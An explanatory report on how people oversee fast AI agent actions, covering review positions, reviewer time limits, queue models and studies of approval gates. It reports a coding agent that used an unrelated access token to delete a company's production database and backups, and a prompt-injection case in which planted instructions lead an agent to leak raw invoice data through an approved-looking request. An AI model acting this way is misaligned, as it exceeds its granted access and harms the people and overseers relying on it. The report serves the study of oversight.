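# Human review of fast AI actions, and why it lags behind governance frameworks

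## What an executive AI action is and how people can oversee it

Human oversight of AI means monitoring what an AI system does and intervening when it threatens to cause harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity, assigned to someone who has the means to intervene, that succeeds when harm becomes rarer or less severe. People overseeing older systems usually checked a single output, such as a risk score, which they then used or ignored. Newer systems also take actions, such as paying invoices, changing servers, sending messages and making decisions that managers used to make, often faster or in greater numbers than anyone can check.

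A bank might use an AI system to pay its suppliers. In the most cautious arrangement, the system advises by reading invoices, matching them to orders and drafting payments, which a clerk then releases. If the bank connects the system to its payment network, the system executes the payments itself. If the system also compares suppliers and places the next order with one of them, the bank has delegated a management decision, because software now determines whom the bank will owe as well as when it pays.

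Companies have delegated different parts of the payment process to agents. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that, according to the purchasing software company Coupa, its agent assembled 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in five weeks, but a person or a separate system still had to approve their release. In a live pilot by Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, the buyer approves an invoice and an agent then completes the card payment on the supplier's website, according to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*. Letting agents choose the counterparty is still being tested in simulation. iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* describes a test without real funds, presented by JPMorgan and the South Korean firm Hyundai Card in November 2026, in which an agent requested currency quotes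 from three banks and took the best one. In a survey cited in PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card*, 52% of finance chiefs would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, but fewer than a third would let it reallocate budgets.

An *executive action* is an action or decision by an AI system that takes effect outside the model without a further human step. "Executive" here covers both carrying something out (sending the money) and deciding what a manager would otherwise decide (picking the supplier). A drafted payment is not an executive action if a person has to release it. If another program releases every draft that passes a format check, a draft that passes becomes an executive action, even though the drafting agent hasn't changed. The label therefore depends on what happens downstream of an output, and the output's form is a poor guide. European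 law has run into the same difficulty. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* ruling that merely producing a credit score can count as an automated decision.

An *AI agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act as well as produce text. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such systems pursue goals over many steps without asking permission at each one. The language model inside an agent still produces only text. To pay an invoice, it writes a structured request, known as a *tool call*, that names the payment function, the account and the amount. The software around the model, which *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls the harness, manages the credentials and determines whether the call runs. No money leaves the bank until the call runs,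 so the natural place for a check is between the request and its execution.

### Where a person can stand

A person can oversee an AI action before, during, or after it happens, or by setting the limits within which the AI acts. These options differ in what the person can still change.

| Position | At the bank | If the person does nothing | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (in the loop) | Approves each payment | No money moves | Everything about this payment, including whether it happens |
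| During (on the loop) | Watches payments go out and can halt them | The payment goes through | This payment, until it takes effect |
| After (audit) | Reads the log every week | The payment stands | Later payments; this one only if the bank can get the money back |
| Upstream | Sets a spending cap and a list of approved suppliers | The agent works within the existing limits | Which payments are possible at all, but no single payment under way |

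The column on doing nothing matters most for telling the live positions apart. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. They illustrate the difference with a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. That one step reverses what happens when the human doesn't respond. If the clerk goes to lunch, the suppliers go unpaid under a gate, but every payment goes through under a veto window. An overloaded gate therefore produces a queue that people notice and complain about, while overload on the loop goes unnoticed until a bad payment surfaces.

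A reviewer's role depends on whether she can intervene before an action takes effect, not just on when she reviews it. Suppose the bank queues its payments all day and a controller goes through the list at five o'clock, before the money leaves. Baum and Laux would class this as live oversight with a delay, because she can still intervene. If she reads the same list the next morning, after the money has gone, she is an auditor. She can tighten a limit or have the agent reconfigured to protect future payments. Shi and DiFranzo argue that an approval checkpoint records consent too late if it comes after payment.

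Limits set in advance work at any speed because no one has to be present when they apply. A JPMorgan executive gave the example of an agent authorized to make transactions of up to $5 million, with the system automatically rejecting larger requests, according to CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*. But a cap on transaction size would not stop a $40,000 payment to a fraudster's account.

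Baum and colleagues want to rely much more on upstream oversight for agents. If people review every action, they remove the autonomy that was the reason for using an agent, but if they review only totals and patterns, they learn of some harms after those harms have built up. Managers have long handled a similar problem by setting goals and constraints beforehand and judging results afterwards, though the paper concedes that the comparison is weaker than it looks. A manager can ask a subordinate whether she understands why a rule matters and correct her in conversation. An agent has no professional upbringing, and there is no guarantee that a conversation will correct its later behaviour, so the principal has to spell out in advance what a colleague would already know. This is manageable for payments, where a ceiling of $50,000 is easy to write down. It is harder to specify "choose a supplier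 we would not be embarrassed by", which is the sort of judgement a bank delegates when it lets an agent choose suppliers.

In practice, the positions combine. Baum and colleagues propose that the upstream rules specify when the agent must stop and involve a person. The JPMorgan test used a simple version of this. Business Standard's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* reports that transactions within the limits ran automatically, while the system rejected the others or referred them to a human for approval.

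### Two borderline cases

Suppose the controller approves a plan, "pay the forty invoices due this week", and the agent then makes forty payments. She is in the loop for the plan, since nothing starts without her, but not for the individual payments, which go out by default. Baum and Laux accept that a person's position can differ in this way from one process to another. In their example, a driver holds several positions at once because the car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct.

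Approving a plan, then, is a gate for the plan and an upstream limit on its steps. That limit is only as good as whatever ties the steps to the plan, and people tend to assume the steps will follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research in which experienced software developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The Visa pilot relies less on trust. According to The Paypers, it links the payment controls to the buyer's approved instruction and the payment path to the specific invoice, so the earlier approval still constrains the agent when it pays.

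The other case is a person who has a stop button but no alert. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a user in nearly this position, called an observer, who can monitor the agent through activity logs and switch it off in an emergency but cannot otherwise take part. On a purely causal definition she is on the loop, because pressing the button would halt the payments. But she also has to know when to press it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The button provides only the first. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied a similarly strict test to weapons, and counted a weapon with a human on the loop as effectively out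 of the loop where the supervision was too limited. By that standard, the bank's observer is effectively an auditor, reviewing payments after they are made, unless she spends her day watching the log.

An approver can be just as inattentive. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval gate provides no oversight if people pass it as a matter of routine. Baum and Laux go further and reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop, because they consider a required approver part of the process and therefore unable, in that role, to oversee it. Common usage is broader. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, lists approval checkpoints among the forms of human oversight, and an approver who reads what she signs surely provides some. But the worry behind the narrow definition is sound, because a person's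 place in the process does not show whether she is checking.

### Where "human in the loop" comes from

Some of the confusion over "human in the loop" comes from the phrase's earlier uses. Mitchell and colleagues, who mainly argue that prolonged use of agents erodes the skills needed to review them, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human supervises automation and must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential act. In machine learning, the human supplies information for training. In active learning, for example, a system repeatedly selects the examples whose labels it predicts with the least certainty, and an annotator labels them.

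The debate over robotic weapons shaped the familiar terms for human oversight. Human Rights Watch sorted these weapons into those that deliver force only on a human command (in the loop), those that a human operator can override (on the loop) and those that need no human input (out of the loop). The US Defense Department used its own names, and its equivalent of an on-the-loop weapon was a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" (Human Rights Watch, *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots*, 2013). The loop terms are still in use, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) sets out much the same scheme.

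At the bank, a clerk's click to approve a payment can combine three jobs from this history. She should notice a wrong account number, as a pilot would notice a wrong heading. She also authorises the spending, and her click may go back to a developer as training data. These jobs call for different amounts of care. An annotator can work fast and make occasional mistakes, which would be unacceptable when releasing $2 million.

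Companies also use "in the loop" and "on the loop" in confusing ways. At the IT services firm Cognizant, according to TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, "in the loop" means that a person must sign off on transactions that meet legal, regulatory or ethical criteria. "On the loop" means that agents decide alone and the system flags unusual transactions for a person. But a flagged transaction that waits for an answer still needs a person's approval, and the unflagged ones have no live oversight unless someone is watching them. One consultant in the same article calls "human in the loop" a meaningless phrase. That is too strong, but a customer learns very little from the phrase until she finds out what happens when the human does nothing.

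### Governance frameworks and runtime controls

A *governance framework* is a law, standard or policy that assigns duties, roles and records. A *runtime control* is a mechanism that checks, holds, stops or reverses actions while the system is running. Frameworks often describe controls, so the two are easy to confuse. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a paper on "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime". It covers what an agent may do, how a firm assesses proposed actions before they run, and which records the firm keeps, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). Despite its name, the paper is a framework, and a soft one, because it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

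JPMorgan's test had a runtime control, a layer of software that checked the agent's identity, authority and intent before an order could reach the payment system. In the demonstration, it blocked a transaction that would have pushed the sterling balance below its minimum, according to iProUP's report on the test. A bank could adopt the Singapore paper as internal policy without installing such a layer, or install one without deciding who is responsible for its settings. Shi and DiFranzo make a similar distinction between oversight, which can stop an action, and governance, which makes an organisation accountable for it.

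There is some reason to think that controls for stopping AI actions lag behind. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources on AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which details were clear to a reader. The way tools connect the model to the outside world was clear in 40 sources, and monitoring traces in 37. The placement of checkpoints was clear in only 6, and the means of recovery in 2. They chose sources rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and it leaves out controls that companies keep private. The audit also compares parts of the runtime machinery with one another, not governance frameworks with controls.

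Written governance is also far from finished. Only 21% of respondents to a Deloitte survey that TechTarget cites said they had a mature model for governing AI agents, although 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* grants that people cannot approve every action and says they should decide at defined intervention points. Someone still has to build the mechanism that holds a payment at such a point, shows a person what she needs to see and gives her time to judge it. If these mechanisms do lag behind written governance, the lag needs explaining.

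## How much time a reviewer has

A reviewer at the bank can run short of time in three ways. A payment may clear before she can react (*latency*). The agents may make more payments than the reviewers can read, however long each payment stays reversible (*volume*). Or an agent may work all afternoon at a pace anyone could follow, while nobody looks (*duration*). A company that confuses these problems will choose the wrong remedy. Hiring more reviewers won't stop a payment that clears in a second, and a longer cancellation period doesn't help if nobody opens the log.

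### Latency: one action is over too soon

Someone who watches an agent and can halt it has to notice a bad action, get to it (she may be busy with another case), judge it and stop it. The time she has for all this is the *review window*, which runs from the start of the action until nobody can prevent or undo its effect. Oversight on the loop can work only if

time to notice + time waiting + time to judge + time to stop < review window

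Suppose an alert takes 30 seconds to reach the controller, and she then needs two minutes to finish her current case, two more to read the invoice and 30 seconds to cancel the payment, for a total of five minutes. She has plenty of time if the bank can recall a payment for half an hour, but if the money moves instantly, she can't stop it even if she learns to read invoices twice as fast. Stock markets had this problem before AI agents were in use, when trading programs lost money faster than staff could shut them down.

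Designers usually give people more than a moment to respond. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) surveys 19 documented response windows, and those of ten seconds or more include push approvals, one-time login codes and regulated takeover deadlines. The screen-operating agents in the paper took 0.57 to 0.73 seconds to react. At that pace, an agent can act more than a dozen times within a ten-second window.

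The most quoted figures on speed come from computer security. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) argue that a process in which a person must notice, evaluate, escalate and act cannot intervene within 27 seconds, and they call this an architectural impossibility. They are surely right about a 27-second window, but that number is an extreme. It comes from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), which tracks "breakout time", the period between a criminal intruder's first access and the move to a second system. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds, but the average was 29 minutes, which would be more than enough time for our five-minute controller. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also describe the 27-second case as AI-enabled, but CrowdStrike doesn't attribute it to AI in its announcement of the report.

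Their other figure, 22 seconds, is the median time some attackers took in 2025 to hand their access to a second group after breaking in. It comes from Kutscher (2026), *M-Trends 2026*, which reports on the security firm Mandiant's investigations that year. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group now often installing the second group's malware during the initial infection. That leaves defenders less warning, but a hand-off is not yet damage. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, hand-offs occurred in 9% of the investigations, and in one of them about 70 minutes passed before the second group did anything interactive. Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

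The same investigations found a much longer interval that gets less attention, a median of 14 days between an intruder entering the network and anyone detecting the intrusion. In cases like these, defenders are already too late by the time they notice, which is the first term of the condition, so the speed of their judgement hardly matters.

### A deletion with two different windows

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single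 request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups in that volume.

Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but was still far too slow. Even a faster reaction might not have helped. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the programming interface ran such deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them. A customer who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change his mind, so ten minutes would have been ample there. The time available for review therefore depended on how the request reached Railway's systems. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

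Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible, and on the Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. The "reversibility window" that Besanson (2026) defines in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling agents while they run, is a better measure than eventual recovery. It is the time within which someone can undo an action without compounding cost. By that measure, the window had closed by Saturday morning at the latest.

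### What an approval gate does to the problem

An approval gate removes the latency condition, because the action waits for the reviewer. She can take ten minutes or a day over a payment and still prevent it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the cost of this delay as a fixed cost for each review plus a running charge for congestion that at least doubles when the queue doubles. At the bank, the running charge might be late fees and lost discounts, and eventually suppliers who stop delivering.

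An approval gate suits a supplier payment much better than an emergency response, where the delay can itself cause harm. If a security agent tries to cut an infected computer off from the network, waiting for approval gives the intruder more time. The latency condition then applies in another form, because the reviewer has to approve the action before the attacker moves on.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a gate placed after the irreversible step as giving "notification rather than control". Besanson also limits how long an action may wait. In his example, a purchasing agent's orders of €50,000 or more wait up to 600 seconds for a manager's decision. If she doesn't decide in that time, the software denies the order. He insists on denial because a system that approved unanswered requests would approve orders without review when managers were busiest.

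### Volume: more requests than the reviewers can read

A gate can hold an action for as long as necessary, but it cannot create reviewers. If the queue is not to grow indefinitely, the work coming in each hour has to stay below the time available:

requests per hour × minutes per review < reviewers × 60

Suppose, for illustration, that the bank runs fifty payment agents that each take twenty actions an hour, or 1,000 actions in total. If people had to approve every action, at two minutes each, the bank would need more than 33 reviewers, which would largely defeat the purpose of using agents. If the software instead referred 10% of the actions to a person, the 100 requests an hour would take 200 minutes to read, enough to keep 3.3 reviewers fully busy.

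Three reviewers can't keep up. They clear 90 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by ten an hour, and after an eight-hour day a new request waits nearly an hour. Four reviewers have 40 minutes an hour to spare between them, which looks comfortable. But requests arrive in clumps, and some take much longer to judge than others. The usual model for this situation is the *M/M/c queue*, in which requests arrive independently at random, review times vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), and *c* reviewers share a single line. Besanson applies it to human review of agents. The mean wait before a review starts is

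W = P / (cμ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests per hour, μ is the number one reviewer can clear per hour, and P is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a request arrives. With four reviewers, P comes to about 66% and the team can clear 20 requests an hour more than it receives. Dividing 0.66 by 20 gives a mean wait of about two minutes. A fifth reviewer brings it down to about 24 seconds.

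The bank may never hire the fifth reviewer, since a team of five would be idle a third of the time and leaving the post empty would look like an obvious saving. In the table, the team stays at four and only the share of actions that the software refers to reviewers changes.

| Actions referred | Requests per hour | Reviewers' time in use | Mean wait | Requests waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
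| 5% | 50 | 42% | 5 seconds | almost none |
| 8% | 80 | 67% | 34 seconds | almost none |
| 10% | 100 | 83% | 2 minutes | 2% |
| 11% | 110 | 92% | 5 minutes | 16% |
| 11.5% | 115 | 96% | 11 minutes | 40% |
| 12% | 120 | 100% | grows without limit | eventually all |

The wait rises so sharply near full load because reviewers can't save idle time for later. When a burst arrives, they can work through it only with the capacity left over from the ordinary flow. At 100 requests an hour, the four reviewers can handle 20 more, so they clear a backlog of ten in half an hour. At 115 they can handle only five more, so the same backlog takes two hours, and another burst has probably arrived by then. At 120 they have no spare capacity, so the backlog remains.

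Besanson concludes that whoever writes the rule for referring actions is also deciding how many reviewers the company needs, so the company can't settle the two separately. He also compares the mean wait with the reversibility window, and calls human review structurally too slow where the wait is longer. That test is necessary but too lenient. If the bank used his 600-second limit, a mean wait of 300 seconds would pass, yet roughly one request in six would still be waiting when the time ran out.

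The simple model probably makes the bank's situation look better than it is in other ways too. Fifty agents running the same software are not independent, so a new invoice format could confuse all of them on the same morning. Month-end also brings a rush.

Repairs take up reviewers' time too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model teams that check AI drafts and later have to fix the errors they missed. They count the time per task as the review plus the expected repair. If one in a hundred approved payments later took the bank's reviewers an hour of phone calls to fix, the average time per payment would rise from 2 minutes to 2.6. The hourly workload would then be 260 minutes, and four reviewers, who have only 240, would fall steadily behind.

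Rare, long repairs also lengthen the queue more than their average suggests, because everything behind them has to wait. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual work that takes an hour per task, with little variation, with AI-assisted work that averages 51 minutes but occasionally produces a long repair. Although the AI-assisted team is faster on average, its tasks wait longer unless the manual team is already busy more than about three-quarters of the time. These results come from a model with chosen parameters, not from a real office, but the mechanism requires only that repairs are rare, long and done by the same people who handle the other tasks.

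Reviewers can also keep the queue short by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance of an error and examines the draft only if that chance exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with the value of her time, which goes up when other work is waiting. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold climbs from about 11% to about 33%. She then passes drafts unexamined even when she thinks they have a one-in-four chance of being wrong. The model produces this result without assuming that reviewers are tired or lazy, and only experiments can show how attentive real reviewers are. A short queue is therefore poor evidence of adequate staffing, because reviewers may be keeping it short by passing drafts they haven't examined.

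A company also cannot predict its reviewers' workload from its AI system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At the bank's volume and two minutes a case, the first system would keep about thirteen reviewers busy and the second about ten.

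Growing demand makes all of this worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a hard cap on reviewers' total hours, to protect the quality of each review, and shows that if demand keeps growing and capacity doesn't, the share that people review must fall towards zero. If the bank doubled its agents every year and kept four reviewers, the share it refers to them would have to fall from 10% today to 5% next year and 1.25% in three years. The share would have to fall this far whether or not the software had become good enough by then to choose the right 1.25%.

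*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer in advance. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Each of these noticeably raises spending or reduces output, while skimming does no visible harm until a bad payment gets through. That is a good reason to have the software enforce the limit instead of leaving it to a busy manager.

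### Duration: hours of work that nobody looks at

An agent's actions can go unreviewed even when a reviewer has plenty of time to check each one. Suppose an agent makes six payments an hour and the bank can recall each payment until that evening. One person could easily check them all, but if she doesn't open the log again until Friday, it will be too late to recall Monday's payments. AI companies also noticed some of their own agents' actions in 2026 only after a delay.

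Most deployed agents do not yet run for long without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Besanson estimates that a call to a strong language model takes tens of seconds, so ten steps would typically take a few minutes. The duration problem mainly concerns the other 32%, and any system whose owner allows longer runs as they come to trust it.

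Long runs are harder to oversee partly because errors spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes several ways this happens, including "contamination", where the agent stores a mistake and reuses it, and "cascade", where one error affects several later steps. If the bank's agent misreads a supplier's account number at 9:00 and saves it to its notes, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account, and each one looks normal because it matches the one before. If the controller caught the error at 9:05, she would have one payment to recall, but by late afternoon she would have a dozen, some of them already final, and the supplier would still be unpaid.

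The reviewer also has more to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tools that search, group and summarise agents' logs, because a log that nobody can get through is of little use to a reviewer. These tools shorten the reading, but a person still has to start the review.

Making agents stop at intervals for inspection limits how long an error can run, but each stop takes up a reviewer's time. If the controller checks every two hours, an error will run for an hour on average before she sees it, and for two hours at worst. Stopping each of the fifty agents once an hour for a ten-minute inspection would take 500 minutes of review every hour, which is more than eight reviewers' full time. Stopping them every four hours would take only about two reviewers, but the wrong account number could then stay in use for up to four hours. The estimate of two reviewers also assumes,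 optimistically, that four hours of work takes no longer to inspect than one.

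## How well people catch harmful actions, and what affects it

A controller with ten minutes for each payment can still approve a fraudulent one. Besides time, she needs usable evidence, the authority to stop the payment, the competence to judge it and the willingness to try. This list is a practical version of the four conditions for an effective overseer mentioned earlier, which come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The paper leaves competence and time out of its definition because both matter only through the other conditions. A skilled reviewer is more likely to know what is wrong, and a hurried one may not find out. A bank should still list competence and time separately, since it can pay for training and staff.

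### How a review fails

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the reviewer lacks the evidence she needs. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. A careful reviewer who sees only the request will approve it, because the fact she needs appeared several steps earlier.

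Approval prompts in coding tools often show commands without showing what the commands will do to files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and counts uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of them. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code inside the script.

A reviewer who has too little time may have to guess, even when all the evidence is on her screen. For example, a financial controller who has fifteen seconds to veto a payment can't read the invoice before deciding whether to press the button.

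A reviewer lacks authority when their decision changes nothing, for example, when a controller marks a payment as disputed but the bank's software releases it at five o'clock anyway. A lack of competence is harder to notice. A clerk who has handled only domestic invoices can study a currency swap for an hour, with every document open and full power to refuse it, and still not know whether the price is fair.

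Willingness depends heavily on how the company sets up the job. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in the AI system's rankings, so doing one job can make her look bad at the other. They also warn that having to explain every override may deter people from overriding at all. At the bank, a controller who has to write a report for each payment she rejects, but not for those she approves, has a reason to approve. The definition includes self-control because boredom can overcome good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* therefore treats a motivating, satisfying job as part of effective oversight.

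Policies tend to assume that people can meet these conditions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents. Those that called for "meaningful" oversight generally required reviewers who could overrule the algorithm, understood how it worked and did not depend on it. He compared these demands with research on how people behave and found little evidence that people can meet any of them.

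Giving people the authority to override an algorithm often made decisions worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained more people as a result. Explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong advice. People also kept deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check them. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

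Green concludes that weak oversight does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and shifts the blame to the official who signed off. He would require agencies to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before adopting it. His evidence concerns algorithms that advise officials, whereas an AI agent asks for permission to act. In both cases the person reviews an answer the machine has already reached, but a bail decision is very different from a supplier payment. Sterz and colleagues also read the literature more optimistically. They cite operators who did catch automated errors, and research in which practice with a system's mistakes made people better at spotting them. Both readings can be right, since training may reduce a bias without removing it.

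### One dangerous command in a coding session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the largest test of people approving agents' actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's permission by default before running many commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

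The testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a separate check that allows or blocks each action, and it blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed.

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
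| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the people and the software would have caught 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the software alone. If the people's misses had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, in line with their overall catch rate of 13.6%. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands the software missed were hard for people too. A second reviewer adds only what it catches among the first one's misses, which can't be calculated from their overall catch rates.

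The testers also got worse at catching dangerous commands as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. This looks like *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. Part of the drop could have another cause, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

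The 13.6% may not apply to other settings. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the winning option the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and some may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could do much damage, although people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The study also covers only decisions about commands in the middle of a coding task. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side of the comparison, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%.

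Anthropic has some evidence from real projects that points the same way. The company re-graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may also differ in their work and habits.

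I think the experiment is solid evidence that people who are busy with something else often approve commands they should stop, but a poor estimate of what a payments clerk would catch.

### What an approval rate can and can't show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suggests that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show whether they do. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a reviewer who blocks all 10 along with 20 harmless ones has the same 97% approval rate as a reviewer who blocks 30 harmless requests and lets every harmful one through. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, so the experiment with a planted command is much better evidence than the approval rate.

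The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, so they can say no. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it begins, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work to ask about one technical step. But users may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% measures disagreement and is weak evidence of how often people notice danger.

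A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. 65% of respondents said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to engage most readily with whether the agent is doing what they asked, which they can judge directly from a plan.

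Users' settings are a stronger sign of inattention than the 97%, because they show that some users have stopped reviewing actions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, and some users chose it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

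### What better evidence buys

Reviewers may miss harmful actions partly because prompts leave out information they need. Hossain and colleagues tested whether showing more helps, using 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four displays. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
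|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction. She can also open the log entries the statement is based on.

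Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The better arrangement may also have helped, but the estimate is imprecise. After statistical adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers using the log and those using the new arrangement each approved 7 of 30 multi-step violations, the kind the new arrangement was meant to expose. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

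The fullest display also led people to refuse 14.2% of harmless requests, up from 8.3%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and these rates still hold, reviewers using that display would stop about 0.3 more harmful requests per 1,000 and refuse about 58 more harmless ones. That is roughly 190 needless refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. A bank might accept that for payments of $2 million, but surely not for every file an agent wants to read. Reviewers also took twice as long to decide, so each could handle half as many requests.

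With the plain prompt, these volunteers still stopped 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The most likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were harmful and judging them was their only task, while Anthropic's testers were writing software and met one dangerous command in a session. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, catch rates in real work should be closer to those of Anthropic's testers, because a payments clerk, for example, may see thousands of honest invoices for each fraudulent one.

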